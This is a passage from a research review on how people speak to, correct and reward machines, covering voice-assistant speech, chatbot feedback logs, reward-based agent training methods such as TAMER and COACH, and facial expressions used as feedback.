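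Word choice gives mixed support for this explanation. *Investigating syntactic priming cumulative effects in MT-human interaction*, a study of machine translation, mentions research in which people matched the vocabulary of human and virtual partners to a similar degree. That would make sense if people reuse words because recently heard words are easier to produce, whoever said them, which is one of the explanations in *Lexical alignment in triadic communication*. Blevins's results also fit this account.

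Speech provides better evidence that beliefs about a machine's abilities matter. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024), 68 adults and 49 children aged 7 to 12 read short sentences such as "The word is seed" aloud over a video call. They read one list to a human experimenter and another to an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa. The experimenter and the Echo followed the same script, asking for each word, reporting what they had heard and asking the participant to repeat the sentence. The script included feigned uncertainty about 4 of the 24 words, such as asking whether a word was "pick" or "pig". The Echo played its lines on a timer, so its real ability to recognise speech made no difference.

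People spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to the Echo. Cohn and colleagues' estimates imply that sentences took about 10% longer, while pitch rose by only about a sixth of a semitone. Children accounted for most of the rise in pitch, and they raised it further when the Echo seemed to mishear them. The two partners made equally many mistakes, so something else must explain why people treated them differently. Cohn and colleagues think people expected the device to misunderstand them. Children have more reason to expect this, because speech recognition software has misunderstood them more often than it has misunderstood adults.

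This is exaggeration toward a machine, but only in the form of speech, because the participants were reading words aloud and had no opinion to overstate. Cohn and colleagues measured only duration and pitch, so they can't say whether people pronounced individual sounds more distinctly. Other studies have found similar slowing in adults, but the evidence on pitch is less consistent. In a German experiment that Cohn and colleagues cite, children aged 5 and 6 raised their pitch and volume more for an apparent human than for a voice assistant.

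Speaking carefully to a device can be a sensible precaution. In *Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools*, Alexa recognised words less accurately when people spoke fast. But the precaution can become a habit, and participants in the Echo experiment kept speaking slowly to the device even after it had recognised their words correctly. A system trained on human conversations to treat slow, high-pitched speech as a sign of irritation could therefore mistake ordinary care for annoyance, and would do so more often with children.

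People do not consistently underestimate machines, though. In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, Petrasch and Jucks (2026) tested whether people expect a chatbot to notice sarcasm. They showed 327 students in German-speaking countries six short conversations between a student and ChatGPT's voice function. In one, a student called Hannah asks how long the cafeteria will be open, and the chatbot says another half hour. She finds the doors locked and replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." In another version, she finds the cafeteria open and says the same words.

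When things had gone wrong, participants described the remark as sarcastic in 82% of their answers and said the chatbot would take it that way in 36%. When things had gone well, they said so in about 1%. The chatbot could not have known about the locked doors, and the recorded voice spoke the line neutrally in both versions, so in over a third of the answers participants credited it with an insight that required information only they and Hannah had. They less often expected it to act on that insight. When asked to choose its likely reply, they picked an apology or similar response 18% of the time when things had gone wrong and 4% when they had gone well.

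The experiment had no human listener for comparison, so it can't show whether people overestimate chatbots more or less than they do other people. The participants were also watching someone else's conversation. Still, the results suggest that a person can doubt that a machine will recognize her words and yet overestimate what it knows about her situation. She might then pronounce every word carefully but not mention that the doors were locked. A system that learned from the conversation could record her sarcastic "thanks" as praise.

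### Corrections in chat logs

People also point out chatbots' mistakes more directly. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 108 conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. They labelled each user message after the first as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. Negative feedback included rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake, explaining how to fix it and asking for missing information.

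Of the 34 WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues picked at random, 30 had feedback in the second message. From the fifth message onward, 85 of 86 messages contained feedback. The LMSYS figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25, but those conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them, so they are weak evidence of how common feedback is. The WildChat sample is small and leaves out people who asked one question and left. Still, written feedback seems to be far more common than clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

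The frequency depends on a broad definition of feedback. A user who asks a chatbot to label an axis on a graph may be criticising the graph, or she may only now have realised that she wants a label. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been a good answer to the original question. The researchers used a language model to sort the negative feedback from real chats, and it classified only 48% as feedback that would apply to other users who asked the same thing.

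Positive feedback was rare in Liu and colleagues' sample. People may leave out praise for the same reason they leave out "please", but nobody has compared these conversations with matching ones between people. Praise can also be a poor guide to quality. Liu and colleagues found that some LMSYS users praised a chatbot for going along with harmful requests, to encourage it.

Software also has trouble finding the feedback. Liu and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini whole conversations and examples of what to look for. It found about 36% of the messages the researchers had labelled as feedback, and about 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

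Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints is useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini write better answers to questions whose original answers had drawn negative feedback, showing it the complaint in one version and only the question in the other. They then trained two smaller models on 20,000 of the new answers at a time and had GPT-4 score the results. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised one model's score on short questions from 6.4 to 6.9 but lowered its score on longer, harder questions from 28 to 23. Across both models and both datasets, the complaints raised scores on short questions in three of four comparisons and lowered them on hard questions in all four. They suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

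Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such results underestimate how much the feedback helps, because the language models that score the answers often miss the improvement. They had one model revise answers from real chats with and without the user's feedback, and a second model check whether each revision addressed the complaint. Feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. In cases where only the revision made with feedback succeeded, the second model rated that revision better overall just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

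The success rates from real chats are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that has read a complaint will naturally address it, whether or not the complaint was right, and the automatic checks agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by planting errors in good answers, so they knew what a correct revision had to fix. Feedback still helped, and human and automatic checks agreed well. But they did not train any models on the revised answers, so their results don't overturn the finding that complaints can make a trained model worse on hard questions.

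The results on the planted errors also give some idea of how many fewer errors a model fixes when people simplify their feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model write each piece of feedback at three levels of detail. The smaller model fixed 49% of the errors without feedback, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to solve it. Dropping a "please" from that last kind of feedback should make very little difference, but shortening it to "wrong" removes about two-thirds of the benefit.

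## Rewards and reactions used as lessons for a learning machine

A user who tells a chatbot how to fix its answer usually wants a better answer right away. If she thinks the chatbot will remember the correction next week, her message is also a lesson, and she may word it differently. This is comparison (b), between a machine that learns and one that does not. Researchers who study how people train machines rarely include a control group who think the machine can't learn. They mostly tell all participants that the machine learns and then examine how participants teach it, so the results show more about what people's lessons look like than about how lessons differ from ordinary reactions.

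### One reward, one label

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person watches an agent act and rewards or punishes it, and the agent changes its behaviour in response. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that the trainer doesn't need to be good at the task, as long as she can judge how well the agent is doing.

One popular method of this kind is TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes it in detail. In their experiments, the trainer presses one key for reward and another for punishment, which count as +1 and −1. Because people take a moment to react, the program divides the value of each keypress among the agent's most recent actions. It then fits a model that predicts how much reward the trainer will give for each action in each situation,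 and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

TAMER treats each reward as a label for what the agent has just done. If a trainer rewards a robot for turning left at a doorway and punishes it for turning right, the robot will turn left there. The robot does not calculate where a left turn leads, because TAMER leaves that to the trainer.

These labels are useful only if they stay roughly the same. Knox and Stone expected trainers' standards to shift during a session, so they recommend giving recent rewards more weight. Trainers also change how often they respond. According to Li and colleagues, several TAMER studies found that people gave plenty of feedback at first and very little later. They may have got tired or stopped rewarding things the agent already did well. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Knox and others made the agent behave worse whenever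 feedback slowed. The trainers responded with more feedback, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

### Praise for doing better than usual

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge an action partly by what the learner usually does. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of all three. Bad dogs walked straight across the green, alright dogs avoided it but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest route that avoided it.

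Participants watched their dog make three trips and gave feedback after every step, on a slider from −50 to 50. The slider's markings included a mild electric shock, scolding, "Do Nothing" at zero, praise and treats. The researchers had programmed all three trips in advance, so the feedback had no effect. On the first two trips, each dog behaved as its label suggested. On the third, every dog took the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback on the first step of that trip, which was the same step in all three groups.

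They argue that feedback like this resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*).

Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then goes back to its usual behaviour. V(*s*) is what it can expect if it follows its usual behaviour from the start. The advantage, Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*), is therefore positive when an action is better than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose crossing the green is worth 0 points overall, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and −4 for a good dog. The table shows these invented values beside the feedback people gave.

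| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour (invented values) | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +6 | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −4 | −10.8 | −18 |

Most people with a bad dog rewarded the step, while most people with an alright or good dog punished it. Feedback to bad dogs differed significantly from feedback to each of the other two. Feedback also varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of over 20 points. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

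The advantage formula fits people's feedback to the bad and good dogs but not to the alright one. It predicts no reaction when a dog does what it always does, yet people punished the alright dog at least as hard as the good one. They had already seen it take the same detour twice and had given feedback each time, so the third detour may have looked like a refusal to learn. If so, feedback depends on how the learner responds to teaching as well as on how well it performs.

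This is a problem for TAMER because people who agree completely about the best route will label the same step differently. The same might happen with chatbots if users rate answers against what they are used to. An answer that impressed users of an early version could then disappoint users of a later one, and a developer who pooled their ratings would be combining ratings made on different scales.

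MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH that interprets feedback as advantage, which is the value of an action (Q) minus the value of the learner's current behaviour (V). Positive feedback makes an action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. COACH also allows for a trainer who gradually stops giving feedback. As an action becomes a habit, V rises towards Q and the advantage falls to zero, so a trainer whose feedback matches the advantage stops responding to that action. COACH leaves the behaviour unchanged when the feedback stops.

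With TAMER, weak praise can undo a lesson. The researchers showed this with a small wheeled robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball. They gave it many quick rewards for staying still in front of the ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. For example, if the quick rewards had added up to 10 points for staying still, against 4 for moving forward, a single reward of 1 would be a much lower label and would reduce the robot's estimate for staying still. Once that estimate fell below 4, the robot would move forward.

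With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes. It failed to learn two of them with TAMER, both of which combined simpler skills. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who used the teaching strategies COACH was designed for, so ordinary users might not see the same benefit.

### When circling pays better than arriving

TAMER considers only the next reward. Conventional reinforcement learning adds up all future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later ones count for less:

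total = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

This lets an agent accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. But it can fail badly when the rewards come from a person who praises each good step.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, use the example of a dog that has to reach a house without walking through the garden. The yard is a three-by-three grid. The dog starts at the bottom left and the house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares are garden. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

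Suppose the owner gives +1 for each step forward along the path and for leaving the garden, and −1 for each step into or within the garden. The correct route earns 4 points and ends the session. But the dog could instead go up twice, right once, down twice through the garden, and left to where it began. This lap earns 3 points on the path, loses 2 in the garden and gains 1 for leaving it, for a total of 2 points, and the dog can repeat it as many times as it likes.

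At a discount factor of 0.99, endless laps are worth about 34 points and the correct route is worth 3.9. The owner would have to give about 32 points for entering the house to make the correct route the better choice. Pacing back and forth on the path earns nothing if she punishes each step back as much as she rewards each step forward. If she doesn't punish the steps back, pacing earns an average of half a point per step. Knox and Stone calculate that this adds up to about 50 points at the same discount factor.

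Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. It arises because trainers tend to give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one gave more reward than punishment, including eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines in a game. The exception gave equal amounts.

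Knox and Stone then took models of the rewards that 19 of the car trainers had given and had another algorithm maximise the predicted reward at various discount factors. With no discounting (γ = 1), all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The car collected more predicted reward this way than by reaching the top of the hill.

Those trainers had been teaching an agent that ignored future rewards, so they had no reason to avoid creating loops. In a second experiment, people therefore taught a simulated robot to find its way through a maze while its algorithm used the discount factor (γ) being tested. The analysis included 42 people. The robots reached the goal less often as γ rose, and about 87% of trainers gave rewards that added up to a net gain around at least one loop.

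These trainers did seem to adapt. At γ = 0, all of them gave more reward than punishment, but at 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment. One participant who trained a robot at 0.9 said the robot barely responded to reward and that only the punishment key worked. But trainers also have more to punish when a robot wanders around a maze, so the totals can't show whether they responded differently to any particular step.

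Engineers can avoid some of the damage from trainers' generous rewards by changing the task. Knox and Stone sent the robot back to the start after each success and counted the next trip's rewards as part of the same run, so reaching the goal no longer ended the rewards. The robot then learned well even at a discount factor of 0.99. But generous rewards caused problems again in further experiments with algorithms that could not keep every estimate up to date, as is usual in more complex tasks.

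### Rewards as messages

The dog's owner would avoid creating these loops if she saw treats as incentives for a dog that wants as many as possible, but she would create them if she used each treat to tell the dog "that was right". Ho and colleagues designed their experiments to test which description fits people better.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 different dogs, each of which took a single step somewhere in the yard, so Ho and colleagues had each person's reaction to every possible step. They also asked participants which combinations of reward and punishment a dog would enjoy overall. Even by those judgments, 36 of the 39 had given feedback that created at least one loop a dog would enjoy walking. The six-step lap through the garden earned an average of 1.2 points, on a scale where 1 was a few treats and −1 was a mild shock.

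Perhaps people see a biscuit as a reward but praise as a message. In a follow-up, 40 people could give only physical rewards and punishments, and another 40 could give only praise and scolding. The feedback from 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second contained loops of actions that earned a net reward.

Of the original 39 participants, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. A program that took every reward to mean "this step is correct" would interpret the first group's feedback correctly but not the second's.

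Ho and colleagues then studied how feedback changes as a learner improves. They programmed a dog to get better over several simulated days and then to perform perfectly for a week, whatever feedback it received. Participants judged its ability accurately and rewarded each correct step less as time went on, which fits the advantage formula. Under that formula, a fully learned step should earn nothing, but after the perfect week people were still giving about 0.4 points for each one. They may have thought the dog needed reminding, or just liked praising it.

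In two experiments with 180 people each, the dogs were controlled by algorithms that learned from participants' feedback. Two of the algorithms treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted, and four maximised it as a reward. Participants taught the whole task to the dogs that treated feedback as evidence. They taught the other dogs to stay on the path, but these dogs often went back and forth on it and never entered the house.

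Someone who thought of treats as wages would have responded by giving fewer treats for the early steps. Participants rewarded the circling dogs at least as much as the others for those steps, and sometimes slightly more. This comparison tests adaptation better than the totals in Knox and Stone's maze do, because it looks at rewards for the same steps. It suggests that the maze trainers punished more because their robots made more mistakes, though the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

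A third experiment replaced the dog with a virtual four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without treading on a white carpet. People taught him in much the same way and had the same difficulty when the algorithm maximised praise. This is only indirect evidence about human learners, because the participants knew that Alex was virtual. None of the experiments presented the learner as a machine, either. They suggest that people use one style of teaching for quite different learners and keep using it when it fails.

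That style works with human learners because they can interpret it. Ho and colleagues cite research by Meyer and others in which people welcomed praise from a teacher who didn't know their ability. When they thought the teacher did know, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. Someone praised warmly for an easy sum may conclude that the teacher expected very little of her. She takes praise as a comment on how she did relative to expectations, much as MacGlashan's participants used it with their dogs. A program that simply adds up rewards doesn't interpret them this way.

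### Signals chosen for a learner

If feedback is a message, a helpful person will choose it with the recipient in mind. Milli and Dragan, who contrasted the literal walker with one who crosses the grass to show that it is allowed, give formulas for demonstrations that can be adapted to reactions. A literal person chooses a signal according to how well it fits her evaluation:

P_literal(signal | evaluation) ∝ exp(fit of the signal to the evaluation).

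The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities scaled so that they add up to 1. A learner that takes her literally, and considers every evaluation equally likely to begin with, infers

P_learner(evaluation | signal) ∝ P_literal(signal | evaluation).

A teaching person anticipates this inference. She chooses a signal according to how strongly it will point the learner to the right evaluation:

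P_teaching(signal | evaluation) ∝ P_learner(evaluation | signal).

Suppose a woman either likes or dislikes each song her tablet plays, and she can frown, smile faintly or smile broadly. In the table, the probabilities for her literal reactions are invented, and the other values follow from the formulas.

| Signal | Literal, if she likes it | Literal, if she dislikes it | Learner's estimate that she likes it | Teaching, if she likes it |
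|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frown | 10% | 65% | 13% | 8% |
| Faint smile | 60% | 30% | 67% | 40% |
| Broad smile | 30% | 5% | 86% | 52% |

The listener's most natural response to a song she likes is a faint smile, but she sometimes smiles faintly at songs she dislikes too. A broad smile is less natural but a much clearer sign that she likes the song. So when she is teaching, the probability that she smiles broadly rises from 30% to 52%, although she likes the song no more than before. She is exaggerating without intending to mislead, unlike when she gives feedback to impose her own goals on a system that serves other people. Li and colleagues report that people exaggerated their expressions after hearing that a game-playing agent would learn from them.

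This kind of exaggeration can help even a learner that takes it literally. In the example, the learner's average confidence in the right answer rises from 67% to 69%. But if the system also uses the breadth of her smile to measure how much she liked the song, it will overestimate her enthusiasm.

Engineers still have to decide which kind of person to assume. Milli and Dragan's proof favours the literal assumption when nobody knows whether people are teaching. Milli and Dragan also tested both assumptions on demonstrations that 60 people had recorded for an earlier experiment by Ho and others. Each person walked across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three colours was either safe or took away 2 points. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group was told that another person would watch their walk and then cross a different grid, and that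 they would earn that person's points as well.

This comes close to comparison (b), because both groups faced the same task and only one had a learner, but that learner was a person. The teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which gave the learner more information without losing the teachers any points.

Milli and Dragan had two simulated robots infer from each walk which colours were safe. One, the literal robot, assumed the person was not trying to teach, and the other assumed the person was. The literal robot was more accurate with both groups, although its lead with the teachers was not statistically significant. Both robots did better with the teachers' walks than with the others, so teaching helped, but the robot designed to expect it gained no extra benefit.

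One reason may be that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model better described 90% of the other group. In simulations, this mixture lowered the teaching robot's accuracy by ten percentage points, to 90%, and barely affected the literal robot. That drop was too small to explain the result with real people. Milli and Dragan also gave the teaching robot a blended model that predicted people's steps far better, but the robot's inferences did not improve.

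They explain how this can happen with a small example, adapted here to songs. Suppose a woman likes three songs, smiling at two and showing no reaction to the other. She dislikes six, frowning at four and showing no reaction to two. In an observation model that gets these rates exactly right, she has no reaction to a third of the songs she likes and a third of those she dislikes. A program that uses this model and assumes that she likes half of all songs will treat a blank face as equally likely to mean like or dislike. With a less accurate model that exaggerates how often she looks blank at songs she dislikes, the program will count a blank face as a probable dislike and be right two times out of three. The less accurate model does better only because its error offsets the program's false assumption that she likes half the songs. Adding a correct description of teaching to a system can therefore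 make its inferences worse if the system's other assumptions are wrong.

### Feedback that begins before the action

People who are teaching also watch for signs of what the learner is about to do. In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues (2020) had 23 people teach a humanoid robot called iCub to point to balls in a particular order, using a joystick to give continuous feedback from −100 to +100. The robot only pointed in one session, while in the other it looked at a ball before pointing to it and showed facial expressions that reflected how its learning was going. When it was unsure, it first moved its hand around in mid-air.

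When the robot only pointed, people began giving feedback on average about halfway through the movement. When it looked first, they began during the look, and their feedback was clear by the time its arm moved. Matarese and colleagues show this with average curves and report no statistical test of the timing. The sessions also differed in other ways, but gaze is the most likely cause because the joystick movements changed so sharply during the look.

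The robot learned in both sessions, so this does not test comparison (b), but it does show that the timing of a lesson depends on what the learner reveals. People also pushed the joystick slightly towards negative while the robot's hand hovered, before it had pointed at anything. Matarese and colleagues think these people had noticed that the robot needed help and were trying to tell it something. A program that treated those signals as ratings of a finished action would misinterpret them.

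A learning program can also credit early feedback to the wrong action. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, people typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, and their version of TAMER credited feedback to actions from that interval. Suppose a robot points to the wrong ball and then immediately looks at the right one. The person pushes the joystick forward as soon as she sees where it is looking. A program that credits feedback to whatever the robot was doing half a second earlier may credit her approval to the pointing. To avoid this, engineers could treat the look as the start of the next action.

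## Posed and exaggerated facial expressions

Someone who teaches a machine with a keyboard or joystick knows which of her signals count, but she may not know that a camera is also reading her face. If she finds out, she can start making faces on purpose. A smile she makes for the machine is a posed expression, while one that appears on its own when the machine does something right is spontaneous. Two research teams have filmed people's faces to see whether an agent could learn from them. They took opposite approaches to comparison (c), between people who know that a channel trains the machine and people who don't. One team asked some participants to use their faces as feedback, while the other avoided mentioning facial feedback.

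### The face as a second reward key

Li and colleagues ran their experiment at NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes training a program to play a version of *Super Mario Bros*. The program used TAMER, and visitors pressed keys to reward or punish it. They came in groups of up to four, usually families or friends, and sat in the same room facing away from each other, each with a camera on their screen. The researchers analysed data from 498 visitors, after excluding some for reasons that included misunderstanding the instructions and pressing keys at random.

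All participants trained the program by pressing keys for reward and punishment. The researchers told about half of them that the program would also learn from their faces, and asked them to look happy when they rewarded it and sad when they punished it. In fact the program learned only from the keys, because reading faces in real time outside a laboratory was still too difficult. More than half of the participants saw a leaderboard with the names, scores and ranks of everyone in their group. The face instructions and the leaderboard were assigned independently, so some participants had both and some had neither.

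Li and colleagues measured how lively each face was by using software to track 512 points on it. They removed whole-head movement from the data and looked at the second before and the second after each keypress. They rated a part of the face as livelier the more the position of its point varied within those two seconds.

People told to use their faces moved their mouths more than people who used only the keys. Among those with a leaderboard, the instruction also increased movement in the upper cheeks and forehead. Li and colleagues conclude that the instruction made people exaggerate. They published maps of where the differences were statistically significant, but not the sizes of those differences, so the amount of exaggeration is unknown.

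They also trained a neural network to predict, from the same two seconds of video, which key the person had pressed. They tested it only on people who were not in the training data. The table shows its accuracy; random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Group | People | Reward presses | Punishment presses | All presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Told to use faces | 100 | 65% | 73% | 70% |
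| Leaderboard | 135 | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Leaderboard and told to use faces | 154 | 79% | 75% | 78% |

The instruction to make a matching face with every keypress raised overall accuracy by four or five points, which is surprisingly little. The fast pace may explain the small gain. The network's data included about 207,000 keypresses, or more than 400 per person, which is about one every two seconds in a 15-minute session. Switching between happy and sad faces that fast is hard, and the video around one keypress would often have included another. Posing might make a bigger difference in a slower task.

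The experiment can't show how merely knowing that a machine learns from their faces affects people. Li and colleagues told participants that their faces counted, but also told them which faces to make, so participants may have moved their faces more just because they were following instructions. The camera alone can't explain the difference, because every participant sat in front of one and had signed a consent form for the recording.

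The instruction also turned smiles into explicit feedback, because a smile that someone makes to match a reward keypress is as deliberate as the keypress. A network that recognises the smile is partly detecting the same signal a second time, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would recognise an unprompted reaction.

### A leaderboard of relatives

The leaderboard affected faces at least as much as the instruction did. It increased movement across almost the whole face and raised the network's accuracy by seven or eight points. When Li and colleagues compared the two groups, people with only the leaderboard had livelier faces than people with only the instruction, but the difference was significant only around the eyebrows, mostly the right one. Because the comparison covered 512 points on the face, a difference in such a small area could be due to chance.

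With the leaderboard, participants knew that their sister or friend could see how well their Mario was doing, but they got no new information about how the program learned. Participants faced away from each other, so any smile for a relative would have been for someone who couldn't see it, as in the mock interview. The leaderboard also made the game more exciting, though, and people may have smiled because they were winning. The experiment can't separate the effect of a human audience from that of higher stakes.

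In the table, the leaderboard improved recognition of reward presses by 13 or 14 points but of punishment presses by only one or two. The instruction helped with both about equally. The leaderboard's uneven effect would make sense if people smiled when their Mario did well and they moved up the ranking, but showed no more displeasure than usual when he did badly.

Part of the leaderboard's effect may come from the amount of training data. Li and colleagues seem to have trained a separate network for each group, since their figures for random guessing reflect each group's own mix of rewards and punishments. The leaderboard groups were larger, so their networks had more faces to learn from. The amount of data can't explain why the instruction helped people without a leaderboard, because that group was the smallest.

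Li and colleagues then replayed the recorded training sessions with the network's guesses in place of the keypresses. In the first three groups, the program played only slightly better than it did with random feedback. Finishing a level is worth 100 points, and in the group with both the leaderboard and the instruction, the program scored around 10, compared with about 20 when every guess was correct.

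These scores also depended on key presses, which a household robot would not have. The network only had to interpret faces at moments when somebody had pressed a key, so it never had to detect whether an expression was a judgment.

### Reactions "recorded for research purposes"

Cui and colleagues wanted reactions that people would have had anyway, so their method, EMPATHIC, learns to interpret facial expressions using people who have a reason to care what the agent does but haven't been told to teach it. In their study, 17 people, mostly computer science students, watched a bus drive around a grid on a screen. The bus earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car.

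Each participant began with poker chips worth $12 in real money and paid $4 to lease a bus for each of three sessions. After each session, the researchers added or removed chips according to how the bus had done. This let them assume, without asking, that people were pleased when the bus picked up a passenger and annoyed when it crashed. The bus sometimes headed for passengers and sometimes for roadblocks or parked cars, regardless of the person's facial expressions. The researchers told participants only that their reactions were being "recorded for research purposes".

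That wording doesn't guarantee natural expressions. The participants knew they were on camera, and 13 of the 17 had studied AI, so some may have guessed what the videos were for. Cui and colleagues also hoped handling poker chips would make people react more strongly. If it did, the participants' faces were livelier than those of people with nothing to lose. The same may be true of the museum visitors who had a leaderboard.

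EMPATHIC turns these reactions into rewards in two steps. First, software measures the movements of the facial muscles and head in each frame of video. A neural network then uses the measurements from a short period after an event to estimate the probability that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. The network gets no information about the game, so in principle it can interpret reactions to a different task.

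The second step combines the estimates. Three kinds of object can be matched with three rewards in six ways, and the program starts by treating all six as equally likely. If the bus picks up a passenger, the network might estimate from the viewer's face a 50% chance that the pickup was worth +6, a 30% chance that it was worth −1 and a 20% chance that it was worth −5. The program multiplies each matching's probability by the network's estimate for the reward that matching assigns to passengers, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The chance that passengers are worth +6 rises from 33% to 50%, and after a second pickup with the same reaction it reaches 66%. Many weak readings can produce a confident estimate, provided their errors don't all point in the same direction.

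Cui and colleagues tested the network by having it rank the three objects for each participant, using a session they had left out of its training. It did better than chance (p = 0.0024), meaning random rankings would do this well only about once in 400 tries. But it had trained on other sessions with the same people, so this result doesn't show that it would work on new people.

The faces also conveyed little information. Six of the researchers tried the same task, watching the reactions without knowing which object was which. Five did better than chance on average, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin.

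Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, typically after about a second and a half. Smiles were common but weren't associated with either kind of event. Li and colleagues had asked their participants to treat a happy face as a reward. The people watching the bus had no such rule, so a program that assumed one would often have misread their smiles.

In a further test, the bus learned from the faces of ten new people while they watched. It earned more than a bus that drove at random in nine of the ten sessions, but became nearly certain that passengers were the best target in only three. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers recruited friends, tested them at home and didn't pay them. Cui and colleagues suspect that the lack of pay and practice made the results worse. But the friends may also have known that the bus was learning from their faces, and if they tried to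 help it, the test was closer to the museum experiment than to the original recordings.

Fourteen of the original participants also watched a robot arm sort objects. They earned $2 for each can it put in a recycling bin and lost $1 for each wrong item. Cui and colleagues used the network from the bus game, with a slightly simpler training objective, to score how positive people's faces were in eight episodes. The ranking of episodes by these scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the ranking by money earned, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. This is good evidence that some reactions carry over from one task to another. But the scores were averaged over many viewers, and a robot with one owner could use only that person's face.

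### Smiling through real frustration

*Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) offers a precedent for the puzzling smiles at the bus. The researchers recorded frustration in two ways. In the first, an animated character on a computer asked 15 employees of a large company to describe one of their most frustrating experiences and encouraged them to show their frustration in their face and voice. In the second, 27 MIT graduate students thought they were testing a web form.

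The form was meant to annoy the students. It rejected the date, required at least 500 characters of biography, blocked copying and pasting, and displayed a claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. It then showed almost unreadable CAPTCHAs and rejected whatever the students typed. Finally, the students had to look at the camera and explain why they had been slower than most people. Both groups also provided clips of delighted and neutral expressions.

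About 90% of the employees didn't smile while acting frustrated, but about 90% of the students smiled when they really were frustrated. A program that learned from the employees that a smile rules out frustration would be wrong about nine out of ten frustrated students.

Hoque and colleagues trained and tested separate programs on each group, rather than testing a program across the two. The programs used both faces and voices to distinguish frustration, delight and neutral expressions. The best program was right 88% of the time with the employees and 48% with the students. Five types of program averaged 42% with the students, not much better than the 38% that a program would get by calling every clip neutral.

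The groups differed in more than posing. The employees were talking about an old experience, while the students had just failed at something and had to explain themselves on camera. Some of the students' smiles may have come from embarrassment. Hoque and colleagues added a second warm-up question because they noticed that many people laughed awkwardly when they first had to speak to the camera.

Hoque and colleagues also considered whether the students smiled out of politeness, since they were at the same university as the researchers, but each student was alone in the room. However, they cite an experiment by Fridlund in which people smiled as much at a pleasant video when they believed their friends were watching it in another room as when the friends were beside them. The students may likewise have been smiling for an imagined audience, even though they had only a web form in front of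 them.

Spontaneous smiles can still be informative if a program measures more than whether they occur. Hoque and colleagues collected 34 smiles from students who were filling in the form or watching a funny video of a baby. A program that tracked how each smile grew and faded identified the situation correctly 92% of the time, compared with 69% for human judges. However, the smiles at the video lasted almost twice as long on average, so the program may partly have learned to distinguish watching a video from typing.

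### Robot mistakes that people don't show

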